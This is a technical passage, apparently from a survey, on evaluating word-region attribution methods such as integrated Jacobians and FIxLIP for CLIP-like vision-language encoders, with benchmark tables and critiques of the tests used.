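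There is a good case for leaving out pairs of words. CLIP's score is a dot product between a picture and a caption, and in the worked example $y_1$ and $y_2$ have no joint effect on the score unless $x_2$ is present. Their entry of 1/3 or 1/2 is an average over masks with and without $x_2$. A table with only word-region pairs is also much smaller, and it shows directly which word matched which region.

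But such a table can hide how words combine. Suppose $x_2$ is a region showing a sausage in a bun, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the words "hot" and "dog". The product $x_2y_1y_2$ describes a model that recognises the food only from the two words together. The sum $\tfrac12x_2y_1+\tfrac12x_2y_2$ describes a model in which each word matches the food separately. Integrated Jacobians give each word an entry of 1/2 with the region in both models. Shapley-Taylor gives the word-word pair 1/3 in the first model and 0 in the second. This difference matters for studying how CLIP processes phrases. The same argument applies to pairs of regions, such as when two patches each show half of an object.

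### What it means to remove a part

Integrated Jacobians change all the parts of an input together rather than removing them one at a time. Masking methods remove some parts and leave the others intact, so every score they use comes from an input that CLIP actually processed. They also work without access to the model's internals. However, they need many samples, and their results depend on what replaces a missing patch and on how many parts are missing at once. Gradient methods do not need this sampling, but they rely on intermediate vectors that real inputs may never produce.

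Masking also leaves the choice of parts open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the players in a Shapley calculation need not be raw inputs, so a whole phrase can be one player. This can remove the disagreement in the table. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are always kept or masked together, the score has only two word-region pairs, which match the phrase with $x_1$ and with $x_2$. Shapley-Taylor, faithful Banzhaf and the bilinear surrogate all give each pair exactly 1, as does summing the columns of the integrated-Jacobian table. When a phrase such as "hot dog" clearly works as a unit, treating it as one part is safer than interpreting the entries for its separate words.

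### Whether to preserve the total

When entries add up to a known total, each can serve as a share of it, and a wrong sum reveals a mistake. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) treats this property as preferable only in some contexts. It also shows that Shapley-Taylor preserves the total for every order of arrival, so one can favour some orders over others without losing the property.

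A fit that has to reproduce the total does worse elsewhere. One example is the faithful Shapley interaction index, which *SHAP-IQ* (2023) defines as the only index obtained by this kind of fit that satisfies efficiency along with the three basic Shapley conditions. For $x_2y_1y_2$, it gives 1/2 to each pair, −1/6 to each single feature and no constant. The fit is exact when all three features are present (3/2 − 3/6 = 1) and when none are, but it is off by 1/6 for the other six masks. Faithful Banzhaf at $p=0.5$ is off by 1/8 for all eight masks. The squared errors add up to 1/6 for faithful Shapley and 1/8 for faithful Banzhaf.

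The entries should add up to a caption's score if the goal is to measure how much of that score came from "frisbee" and the frisbee region. A close fit across many masks is more useful for predicting how the score would change if someone covered part of the picture or cut words from the caption.

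## How well the contributions explain the score in tests

Researchers can't check a method's table of word-region contributions directly, because nobody knows the true contributions for a real photograph and caption. Instead they test what should be true if the table is right. If the table gives a patch a large positive contribution, removing that patch should lower CLIP's score. If CLIP matches "frisbee" to the frisbee, the contributions for that word should be concentrated on the frisbee. A method can do well in one of these tests and badly in another, so a good result is hard to interpret without knowing what the test measures.

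### Removing patches or tokens in order of credit

Moeller and colleagues rank the patches of a picture by credit, remove them one after another starting with the highest, and record CLIP's score after each step. They call this conditional deletion because the caption stays whole. If the ranking is good, the score drops early and the area under the score curve is small. Conditional insertion adds the patches in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Both tests also work on the caption's tokens, with the picture left whole.

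The table shows the areas for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO. They depend on the number of parts and the scale of the scores, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Patches deleted (lower is better) | Patches inserted (higher is better) | Tokens deleted (lower is better) | Tokens inserted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
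| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| ITSM, hidden vectors | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| ITSM, final vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

On images, only integrated Jacobians clearly beat a random order. Their deletion area is 20% smaller than the random one and their insertion area is 19% larger. ITSM, which compares patch and token vectors directly, does worse than random when it uses the final vectors. Removing the patches it ranks highest lowers the score less than removing patches at random, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that background patches are often closer to the text than the object is. Zhao and colleagues give a general reason to distrust such maps, which is that the maps use only the forward pass, so the features they highlight may not affect the final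 score.

On text, InteractionLIME and integrated Jacobians are almost tied for OpenAI's model. For an OpenCLIP model that Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO, InteractionLIME has the better area for both deletion (4.05 against 4.32) and insertion (9.89 against 9.26). They suspect that the number of samples explains the difference between text and images. InteractionLIME fits its table to 1,000 masked pairs, which may be enough to rank about ten tokens but too few for almost 200 patches.

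A good result shows that the method found the patches or words that the total score depends on, but not that it paired them correctly. A ranking of patches gives each patch only one position, whichever words it is paired with. If the ranking uses each patch's total over all the words, the three dog-and-frisbee tables with equal sums would get the same result, including the one with the words swapped.

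*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) criticises deletion tests for using images unlike anything the model saw in training. CLIP's score may drop just because patches are missing, whatever they showed. Comparison with the random order partly controls for this because the same number of patches is missing at each step, but removing one compact region leaves a different kind of picture from removing scattered patches.

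To keep the input natural, Moeller and colleagues also tried replacing one object in a caption with another plausible one, so that the caption was still an ordinary sentence but described the picture incorrectly. In most cases, both the score and the credit between the changed word and the object's region went down. This is reassuring, but it tests only whether credit and score move in the same direction.

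### Whether the credit lies on the right object

The pointing game compares a word's map with a box that people drew. Moeller and colleagues take the map for the tokens that name an object and compute two numbers. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the patch with the most credit falls inside the object's box. Energy is the share of the map's positive credit that falls inside the box, so a map with 6 units inside and 2 outside has an energy of 75%. Neither number requires a threshold for deciding which patches belong to the predicted region.

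They used only objects that are the sole example of their class in the picture and have a box larger than one patch. That left about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k. These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, with the median energy over all cases:

| Method | COCO accuracy | COCO energy | Flickr30k accuracy | Flickr30k energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 64.4% |
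| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% | 51.4% | 33.5% |
| ITSM, hidden vectors | 38.1% | 29.8% | 37.4% | 29.5% |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 25.8% |
| ITSM, final vectors | 21.4% | 18.1% | 23.3% | 19.5% |

Integrated Jacobians also lead, by varying margins, for three OpenCLIP models that Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned, and a significance test on the whole distribution of energies supports the lead. For the model trained on LAION, a large public collection of web images and captions, integrated Jacobians reach 61.8% accuracy on Flickr30k, against 51.4% for Interaction-CAM. That comparison is doubtful because Moeller and colleagues list the same two Interaction-CAM figures for Flickr30k under OpenAI's model, which may be a copying error.

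Moeller and colleagues treat Interaction-CAM as integrated Jacobians with a single step and zero references. The 24-point gap in COCO accuracy between the two versions therefore suggests that averaging along the path matters in practice as well as in small worked examples, although their different references may explain part of the gap.

Agreement with a box doesn't show that a map is faithful to the model. An object detector could get a perfect result without using CLIP, by putting all its credit inside the boxes. And if CLIP recognises a tennis racket largely by the court around it, a faithful map would give credit to the court and score lower. Moeller and colleagues found that intermediate energies often come from such context, and in one of their examples, credit spreads onto a tennis court. A low energy can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that the model relies on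 the surroundings.

Comparing methods on the same model keeps the model's behavior constant, but the method with the highest energy could still be the one that most obscures that behavior. Two other results make this less likely for integrated Jacobians. The method also did best in the deletion test on images, which uses no human boxes. Its energies also differ considerably between CLIP models, which would not happen if it simply outlined conspicuous objects.

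A map can also do well in the pointing game without depending on the word. Photographs often have one object that stands out, and a map that highlighted it for every word in the caption would score well whenever that object was the target. Testing whether the map depends on the word requires photographs with several similarly prominent objects.

### Four pictures in a grid

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues built such a test for FIxLIP, which fits single and pair terms to the scores of masked inputs. They combine four labelled ImageNet photographs into a two-by-two picture, for instance of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. The text names one to four of these objects. The word "banana" should have positive credit with the banana photograph and negative or zero credit with the other three.

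For each named object $k$, let $E^+_{\text{in},k}$ be the positive credit between its word and its own photograph, and let $E^-_{\text{out},k}$ be the size of the negative credit between its word and the other photographs. Without a sign, $E$ stands for the total size of the credit, positive and negative together. The result is the share of credit that has the right sign in the right place:

$$\frac{\sum_k\big(E^+_{\text{in},k}+E^-_{\text{out},k}\big)}{\sum_k\big(E_{\text{in},k}+E_{\text{out},k}\big)}$$

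Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli repeated the test with more models and ten classes, some of them different from the original ones. The table gives their results for CLIP's ViT-B/16. The attention heatmap combines the image encoder's attention weights with their gradients. Meta-attributions divide a heatmap among the words by masking words in every combination. The bottom row gives the calculated upper limit for any heatmap that has no negative values and is the same for every word.

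| Method | 1 object named | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heatmap | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP heatmap | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Meta-attributions of Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Meta-attributions of attention | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling for one shared heatmap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

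With four objects named, the heatmaps fall to 0.25, which both papers give as the chance level. The formula counts only credit for pairs, and a heatmap has none, so some rule must first turn the heatmap into a table. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues don't state their rule, but the obvious one is to give every word the same map, and the 2026 results fit it closely. If the map has no negative values, this rule gives exactly 0.25 with four objects, however good or bad the map is. With $m$ objects named, the result is the share of the map's credit on the named photographs, divided by $m$, so it can't exceed $1/m$.

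Heatmaps therefore fail with several objects because of how the measure is defined. Their score of 0.25 does not measure whether the map correctly shows what the total score depends on. The fair comparison is the single-object column, where the attention heatmap scores 0.77, higher than both integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP. On MetaCLIP-2, a much larger model, it scores 0.84, against 0.83 for integrated Jacobians and 0.70 for FIxLIP.

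In the original version of the test, on ViT-B/32, the Grad-ECLIP and attention heatmaps got 0.28 with four objects, slightly above what a single shared map without negative values can reach. The conversion there may have been different. Heatmaps of Shapley and Banzhaf values got 0.37 and 0.35, and 0.42 and 0.41 on ViT-B/16. These methods allow negative credit, which offers a simple explanation. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the total size of a shared map's credit is negative. Each photograph is the right one for one word and a wrong one for three, so positive credit counts as correct a quarter of the time and negative credit three quarters of the time. The result is

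$$\tfrac14(1-q)+\tfrac34q=\tfrac14+\tfrac q2$$

A map that is 24% negative would get 0.37 without distinguishing any word from any other.

The same formula makes 0.5 a better benchmark for pair methods than 0.25. A table that gives every word the same signed map, like a heatmap, doesn't distinguish between words, but it can score above 0.25. If its entries have a positive total, less than half of its credit is negative, so it stays below 0.5. Integrated Jacobians, FIxLIP and meta-attributions all score well above 0.5, which is good evidence that their tables link words to the right photographs.

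Negative credit also affects the single-object results. MaskCLIP, a heatmap of similarities between patch vectors and the text, scores only 0.30 with one object, little better than an even spread. Its meta-attributions score 0.86. With one word, the meta-attribution is the map for that word minus the map with the word masked. The subtraction removes the similarity a patch has to any text, whatever the words, which is a real improvement. But it can also turn weak positive values outside the right photograph into negative ones, which the formula counts as correct.

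Among pair methods, integrated Jacobians did best in the original study when the text named more than one object. With four objects, they scored 0.92 on ViT-B/32, while the versions of FIxLIP scored 0.81 to 0.86. This is stronger evidence than a win in Moeller and colleagues' own tests, because the people who ran the comparison had designed a rival method. Meta-attributions of the attention heatmap later scored higher than integrated Jacobians on ViT-B/16 and tied with them at 0.86 on MetaCLIP-2. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli also report that integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP take much longer to compute.

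Even a faithful method may score below 1. If CLIP matches "ball" to part of the tractor, an accurate table will show that match, and the formula will count it as an error. For this reason, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues call the correct pairs a pseudo ground truth. They also use the test to compare models while keeping the method fixed. The inputs are also artificial, since a collage of four photographs is unusual and a list of nouns has no verbs, attributes or syntax. The test shows that a method can separate four unrelated objects, which is much easier than separating parts of a scene that usually occur together.

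### Masking patches and tokens together

Conditional deletion leaves one input intact. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues also mask both inputs at once, which is a harder test because the explanation must predict the score for any combination of remaining patches and tokens. FIxLIP predicts it by evaluating its fitted model on the remaining parts. Integrated Jacobians predict it by summing only the entries that pair a remaining patch with a remaining token, while a heatmap sums only the terms for individual patches and tokens.

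Joint deletion uses these predictions to choose the masks. For every size $k$, a search program looks for the set of $k$ parts with the highest predicted score, $M^{\max}_k$, and the set with the lowest, $M^{\min}_k$. CLIP then scores both sets, and the result is the sum of the differences:

$$\sum_k\big[\nu(M^{\max}_k)-\nu(M^{\min}_k)\big]$$

A random choice gives 0 on average. For a heatmap, the best $k$ parts are always the $k$ with the most credit. With pair terms, the best set of five may not contain the best set of four, because a patch may be worth keeping only if the matching word is also in the set. There are too many sets to try them all, so the search adds one part at a time and may miss the best one.

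Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues ran this test on the 1,000 COCO pairs that CLIP scored highest. FIxLIP did best, while Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians failed to rank the parts correctly. FIxLIP also found parts whose removal raised the score. In one example, its low-scoring set leaves out the faces of a smiling man and child but keeps the words that mention them, and CLIP scores it below a completely masked input. The heatmap method's set still includes the word "restaurant", which keeps its score near that of a completely masked input.

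FIxLIP samples masks that keep each part of the input with probability $p$. It does better with $p=0.7$ when at least half of the input remains, and with $p=0.3$ when less than half remains. Its accuracy falls as the number of patches grows. The experiments don't compare it with integrated Jacobians on ViT-B/16, because the published code for integrated Jacobians ran out of memory on captions longer than 24 tokens, which are common in COCO. FIxLIP used about two million scores for each pair in these experiments, though a dual encoder can compute them from far fewer encodings.

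The other joint test draws random masks instead of searching for extreme ones. For each of 1,000 image-caption pairs, it takes 1,000 masks and computes the Spearman correlation between CLIP's scores and the explanation's predictions. This correlation depends only on how the masked inputs are ranked, so the test can include methods whose entries don't add up to the score. Rival methods reached correlations of about 0.5, and FIxLIP did better, especially when the test masks had the same $p$ as the masks used for fitting.

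A correlation of 0.5 is well above the 0 expected from a random ranking. Some of it probably reflects how many parts remain after masking, since inputs with more parts tend to match better and a method that assigns mostly positive credit also predicts higher scores for them. Unlike its rivals, FIxLIP chooses its terms to minimise the squared error on random masks of this kind, which gives it an advantage in a test that measures almost exactly the same thing. The result shows that single and pair terms can approximate CLIP's response to masking, but it is weaker evidence that FIxLIP's explanations are better in other respects.

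### Winning the grid test and losing the joint tests

Integrated Jacobians can place the credit on the right photographs and still predict masked scores badly. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues think this is because the method leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the picture or within the caption. The earlier "puppy dog" example shows how this can happen, since the dog region adds 0.3 to the score whether the caption has one of the nouns or both.

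The two words play the same role, so integrated Jacobians give each of them 0.15 with the dog region. FIxLIP with $p=0.5$ gives the same two entries. It also gives −0.15 to the pair of words, 0.075 to each single part and −0.0375 to the constant. The predictions are then:

| What remains | True value | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region and both words | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
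| Region and one word | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Region only | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Both words, no region | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| One word, no region | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

A grid-style test would give both methods the same perfect result because it uses only the word-region entries, which are identical. The methods differ under masking. When one word is missing, integrated Jacobians predict half the true value because their table has no entry for the overlap between the words. FIxLIP accounts for this overlap with a negative entry for the pair of words. Its predictions are slightly wrong on all eight masks, but its total squared error is a quarter of that of integrated Jacobians.

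Effects of a single input cause a similar problem. If covering a patch lowers CLIP's score whatever the caption says, FIxLIP can assign that effect to the patch's single term. In integrated Jacobians, the effect cancels out of the four-score difference. This cancellation makes it easier to find which word matched which region, but harder to predict the score of a masked input.

Integrated Jacobians differ from the joint tests in other ways too. Moeller and colleagues usually attribute the score to late hidden vectors, while masking changes the input itself. Their reference inputs are a black picture and padding, whereas the tests set masked patches to an average colour and make the text encoder ignore masked tokens. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues present the missing-terms explanation as their opinion and don't test it separately from these other differences. One could do so by deleting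 FIxLIP's single terms and within-input pairs, keeping its word-region entries, and measuring how far its results fall.

FIxLIP scores lower than integrated Jacobians in most of the grid comparisons, perhaps partly because of sampling. It estimates thousands of entries from random masks, and small errors in pairs that should be zero add to the total credit in the denominator. Its entries are also averages over inputs with much of the picture missing, where CLIP may recognise the objects less well.

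The conditional and joint deletion results are also compatible. When the caption is intact, the prediction depends on each patch's total over all the words, which integrated Jacobians rank well. The prediction also depends on how the remaining words overlap and what each input contributes alone when both inputs are damaged. Neither study compares FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians on conditional deletion, so it is unknown which ranks patches better for an intact caption.

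### Predicting the effect of one removal

All these results are averages over many inputs. Someone looking at a single table may want to know what would happen if a particular patch were removed, and an average can't guarantee the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the output responds to a change in a feature. A method is linear if its credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of its credits for each. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

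Each column of the integrated-Jacobian table is an integrated-gradients map, so the same limits apply to it. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit at (1, 3). Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two regions, and the model multiplies their minimum by a single word's value of 1. A different model that uses only $x_1$ gives the same credits. Removing the second region lowers the first model's score from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the second model's score, so we can't tell from a credit of 0 whether removing a region would affect the score.

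Moeller and colleagues cite the theorems and warn against counterfactual conclusions about individual features. The theorems imply that a patch with no credit could still be essential to the score. A more direct check is to mask that patch and run the image encoder again, preferably with more than one replacement. The theorems don't show that integrated Jacobians fail on CLIP, and the deletion results suggest that the method's ranking of patches is usually informative.

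## What they show about matching objects

Researchers can also use word-region tables to compare models. If the method, pictures and boxes stay the same, a difference in results must come from the encoders or from how well the method suits them. Moeller and colleagues made this comparison for CLIP models with six sources of training data.

The experiment used the same COCO and Flickr30k objects as the pointing game, plus 500 pairs from Hard Negative Captions (HNC), a dataset whose captions follow a template of subject, predicate and object. The main measure is again the energy, which is the share of the positive credit for an object's name that falls inside the object's box.

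### Differences between models

The table gives the median energy in percent for models of ViT-B/16 size. LAION, DFN, MetaCLIP, CommonPool and DataComp are large web collections that differ in how their makers selected the data. For the "tuned" columns, Moeller and colleagues trained each model further on images and captions from the corresponding dataset.

| Training data | COCO | COCO, tuned | Flickr30k | Flickr30k, tuned |
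|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 72.3 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 35.4 | 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 36.7 | 44.6 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 |

Before tuning, OpenAI's model scores 23 points higher on COCO than the best of the five open models, which are within 11 points of each other. Two other OpenAI models, a ViT-B/32 and a convolutional network called ResNet-50, reach 63.5% and 66.3%, also well above the open models. The gap therefore depends more on who trained the model than on its architecture or on which public collection it learned from. OpenAI has not published its training data, so it is hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the training procedure.

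The template captions gave lower energies, 57.0% for OpenAI's model and 40.0% for LAION's. Both the pictures and the caption style differ from COCO's, so either could be the reason.

### Fine-tuning without boxes

The fine-tuning used only CLIP's usual contrastive task, without bounding boxes, and ran for five epochs in batches of 64 pairs. The LAION model's median energy on COCO still rose from 49.4% to 71.1%. The share of cases in which the strongest patch was inside the box rose from 63.3% to 83.2%, about the same as for OpenAI's tuned model (82.9%). The improvements were statistically significant for every model.

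Moeller and colleagues conclude that the models need explicit exposure to some kinds of object, even after training on billions of pairs. Harder comparisons are unlikely to explain the gain, because few of the other 63 captions in a batch will describe a similar scene. The captions may matter more, because COCO's writers had to describe the important parts of each picture, while the text that accompanies a picture on the web may not mention them.

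One of the tuned results contains an error. For the DFN model on COCO, Moeller and colleagues report a median energy of 71.4%, but they also report an energy above 80% in 53.3% of cases, which would put the median above 80%. Tuning did improve the model, since the strongest patch was inside the box in 74.6% of cases afterwards, up from 54.3%.

Fine-tuning did not close the gap on Flickr30k. All five open models remained below the 64.4% that OpenAI's model reached without tuning.

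### Differences between kinds of object

In the untuned LAION model, the average energy ranges from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants are also near the top, and cell phones and baseball bats are near the bottom.

Part of this difference may reflect object size. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the picture would have an energy equal to the box's share of the picture. Without any matching, a snowboard whose box covers 5% of the picture would get 0.05, and a sheep whose box covers 60% would get 0.60. The value for snowboards is therefore about what a map unrelated to the snowboard could produce, and the value for sheep is less impressive than it looks. Dividing each energy by the box's share of the picture would make the classes easier to compare, but Moeller and colleagues do not report this.

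The boxes were the same before and after fine-tuning, so their size cannot explain the gains. The gains were largest, relative to the spread of the values, for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks. In one example, the untuned model produced a negative attribution between a surfboard and its name, while the tuned model clearly identified the surfboard.

### Negative credit between a name and another object

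The surfboard is unusual, because negative credit more often appears between a name and a different object. Moeller and colleagues added up the credit between each name and each box in COCO pictures with two named objects of different classes, each appearing once. The sum was positive for a name and its own box in 97.1% of cases. It was negative for a name and the other object's box in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO.

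The 97.1% is easier to achieve than a high energy, because a box needs only a sum above zero, even if most of the attribution falls outside it. The 65.6% is more surprising. Moeller and colleagues take it to mean that CLIP models penalise mismatches as well as rewarding matches.

However, negative credit can also arise without any detection of a mismatch, because CLIP scales each picture's vector to length one. Suppose a picture's vector before scaling is $(x_1, x_2, 1)$. The dog region supplies $x_1$, the frisbee region supplies $x_2$, and the 1 stands for a part that is also present in the black reference. Let "dog" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "frisbee" the vector (0, 1, 0), leaving the caption unscaled. The dog region then has no similarity to "frisbee". If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1, integrated Jacobians give

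$$\begin{pmatrix}0.69&-0.12\\-0.12&0.69\end{pmatrix}$$

with regions as rows and words as columns. The dog region gets −0.12 with "frisbee" because adding the dog makes the vector longer, and scaling it back to length one shrinks the frisbee's coordinate. This is a real effect on the score. If someone removed the dog, the match with "frisbee" would rise from 0.58 to 0.71. But a tree in the dog's place would have the same effect, whether or not the caption mentioned a tree.

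To help separate the two explanations, one could count how often a name has negative credit with a piece of background as large as the other object's box. If that rate were also about 65%, the negative credit would not be specific to mismatched objects. Moeller and colleagues do not report this control.

The reference can also affect the sign. A patch that matches a word weakly can have a negative entry if its counterpart in the black picture matches the word better. Overlapping boxes, such as those of a horse and its rider, can make credit between a word and the wrong object more positive. So can late patch vectors, because they contain information from other parts of the picture.

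Researchers who use the method disagree about how to treat negative entries. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* calls them "generally considered to be unreliable" and sets them to zero, although Sebastian Padó is an author of both this paper and the CLIP study. This predicted gaze better than the alternatives that kept them. Looking time can't be negative, however, so the result doesn't show that the negative entries are noise.

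The gaze study also excluded a DFN-trained ViT-B/16 model because the target object had negative credit from the verb onwards. Its authors regard this as an artefact of the model or of their software. Because they may be right, a negative entry needs checking before anyone interprets it as a penalty.

Even a genuine negative entry doesn't imply that covering the region would raise the score. In the example, covering the dog improves the match with "frisbee" but removes the match with "dog", so the total falls from 1.15 to 0.71. Similarly, a positive entry doesn't imply that deleting the word would lower the score. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues used FIxLIP to analyse a picture of an elephant with a small bird. The word "bird" had positive credit with the patch showing the bird but negative credit overall, so deleting the word might raise the score.

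### Swapping one object in the caption

The caption test replaces the word for one object with the word for another plausible object and leaves the image unchanged. Moeller and colleagues made the swaps by hand for about 100 COCO pairs and automatically for the template captions. They then compared the two captions' scores, and also the attributions between the original and replacement words and the original object's box.

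| Dataset | Score fell | Credit with the box fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HNC | 89.1% | 74.1% |

These results are good evidence that CLIP responds to the object itself. The two captions differ only in the object they name, so if the replacement fits the setting as well as the original did, the setting alone should not make CLIP score one caption higher. The COCO sample has only about 100 pairs, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

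The two HNC figures differ by 15 points, so in at least 15% of the pairs the score fell while the credit between the word and the box did not. In those pairs, the drop must have appeared elsewhere, perhaps at later words, whose vectors also change when an earlier word changes. For template captions, the entry for the swapped word is therefore a less reliable guide to why the score fell.

A pair also counts as a success when the wrong word gets less credit than the right one but still raises the score, as when the credit with the box falls from 0.10 for the right word to 0.02 for the wrong one.

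### Where the matching fails

To find out what goes wrong, Moeller and colleagues examined COCO cases with an energy below 0.2, about 200 for each of the OpenAI, LAION and DFN models. They sorted them by hand into five types:

- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- credit that spreads just beyond the edge of the box
- objects that are partly hidden or only partly in the picture
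- objects that the model mistakes for something else
- difficult or unusual scenes

The first type accounts for about half the failures in all three models. In a baseball scene, for example, the attribution for "bat" may fall on the player or the field. Moeller and colleagues suggest that the contrastive task may do too little to train models to tell such objects apart, and propose adding training examples that separate them. In the second type, the attributions differ only slightly from the boxes people drew. Hidden objects, mistaken identities and unusual scenes account for a small share of the failures.

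That explanation is plausible, since a caption about a bat is easy to match to a baseball picture without finding the bat, but the count alone doesn't establish it. COCO contains many kitchens, bathrooms and sports fields, and if half the tested pictures showed such scenes, half the failures would occur there by chance. Testing the explanation would also require the share of these scenes among the successes. The cutoff of 0.2 also favours small objects, which are common in sports scenes.

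### What a low energy means

A model can recognise objects better than another and still have much lower energies. According to the gaze study, a DataComp-trained ViT-B/16 picks the right class name for 73.5% of ImageNet photographs, and OpenAI's ViT-B/16 does so for 68.6%. Their median energies on COCO are 38.5% and 72.3%, respectively. Moeller and colleagues interpret low energies partly as gaps in what a model has learned about certain objects. If that were generally true, the DataComp model should be the worse of the two at recognising objects.

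ImageNet photographs usually have one main subject, so a model could do well on them and still be poor at finding an object in a busy scene. Even so, a low energy for "snowboard" is weak evidence that a model can't recognize a snowboard. A more direct test would be to crop the picture to the snowboard and check whether CLIP matches the crop to the right name.

The model may also be able to recognize the object but use other evidence. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues show an example where the word "doll" is linked most strongly to a patch that contains the written word "dollar". Here the low credit on the doll would accurately describe the model. For the snowboard, one could cover first the board and then an equally large part of the slope. If covering the slope lowers the score more, the model relies on the setting.

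The third possibility is that the method is at fault, and recent results on newer encoders show that this can happen. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli ran the four-photograph grid test on MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2 as well as CLIP. These are the shares of credit with the right sign in the right place when the text names all four objects:

| Encoder | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP | Meta-attributions |
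|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84–0.90 |
| MetaCLIP-2, ViT-H/14 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80–0.86 |
| SigLIP-2, ViT-L/16 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80–0.87 |
| SigLIP-2, ViT-B/32 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.82–0.91 |

The low values that integrated Jacobians give for SigLIP-2 reflect a problem with applying the method to that model, not an inability of the model to match objects. Taken alone, these values would imply that SigLIP-2 barely links words to objects, since a table that gave every word the same map could score almost 0.5. But the other methods find clear links in the same models. In their earlier comparison with FIxLIP, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues even found slightly higher values for SigLIP-2 than for CLIP, 0.89 against 0.85 at ViT-B/32 size.

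The cause is unknown. SigLIP-2 combines the patch vectors into the image embedding with a final attention step that uses a learned query, rather than a class token. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli had to adapt three heatmap methods to this design. Integrated Jacobians may need similar changes, such as a different layer or reference.

Second-order attributions seem to work on larger encoders too. Integrated Jacobians scored 0.86 on MetaCLIP-2, although the heatmap method MaskCLIP gave uninterpretable maps for that model. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli suspect that the encoder's 32 layers mix the patches too thoroughly for MaskCLIP. Meta-attributions also suggest that MetaCLIP-2 can distinguish two dogs in one photograph. They link the token "york" to both dogs, but the full breed name "yorkshire" only to the Yorkshire terrier. This is a single example, but it goes beyond the CLIP study, which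 excluded pictures with two objects of the same class.

The evidence about the method is mixed for the LAION model. The model has the same architecture as OpenAI's ViT-B/16, and its energy rose by 22 points after fine-tuning with the same reference and layer, so these choices do not in themselves prevent a good result. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may also change how much the patches have mixed by the second-to-last layer. Running FIxLIP or meta-attributions on the same COCO objects before and after tuning would show whether the model's matching improved or only its fit with the method.

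## What they show about matching attributes

A model's attributions for an attribute word such as "red" can fall entirely on the red parts of a picture even if the model fails to bind the word to the right object. For a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, a model that binds attributes correctly gives "a red cube and a blue ball" a higher score than "a blue cube and a red ball".

### A tidy table from a scorer that ignores word order

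The simplified model from earlier adds up one fixed vector per word. For the picture of the red cube and the blue ball, its table might be:

| | "red" | "cube" | "blue" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube region | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball region | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each word's credit falls entirely on the region it describes, and the score is 0.8. The swapped caption contains the same words, so it gets the same eight entries and the same score, and the model can't be used to tell the captions apart.

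In the table, the maps for "red" and "cube" coincide because the cube in the picture is red, which does not show that CLIP binds the color to the object. They would also coincide for the swapped caption, which calls the ball red. A person could tell that the swapped caption is wrong by comparing the maps for "red" and "ball", but CLIP's score only adds up the entries, and no term in that sum compares one word's map with another's.

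CLIP's text encoder is more flexible than this model because its vector for "red" can depend on the noun that follows. Suppose the swapped caption lowers the credit for "red" on the cube and for "blue" on the ball to 0.1 each. The swapped caption's score then falls to 0.6, and the correct caption scores 0.2 higher. Finding evidence of binding therefore requires comparing the two captions' tables.

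The scores can be tied even when the tables differ, because the changes can cancel. If "red" lost 0.1 on the cube and gained 0.1 on the ball, the entries would depend on word order but the scores would still be equal.

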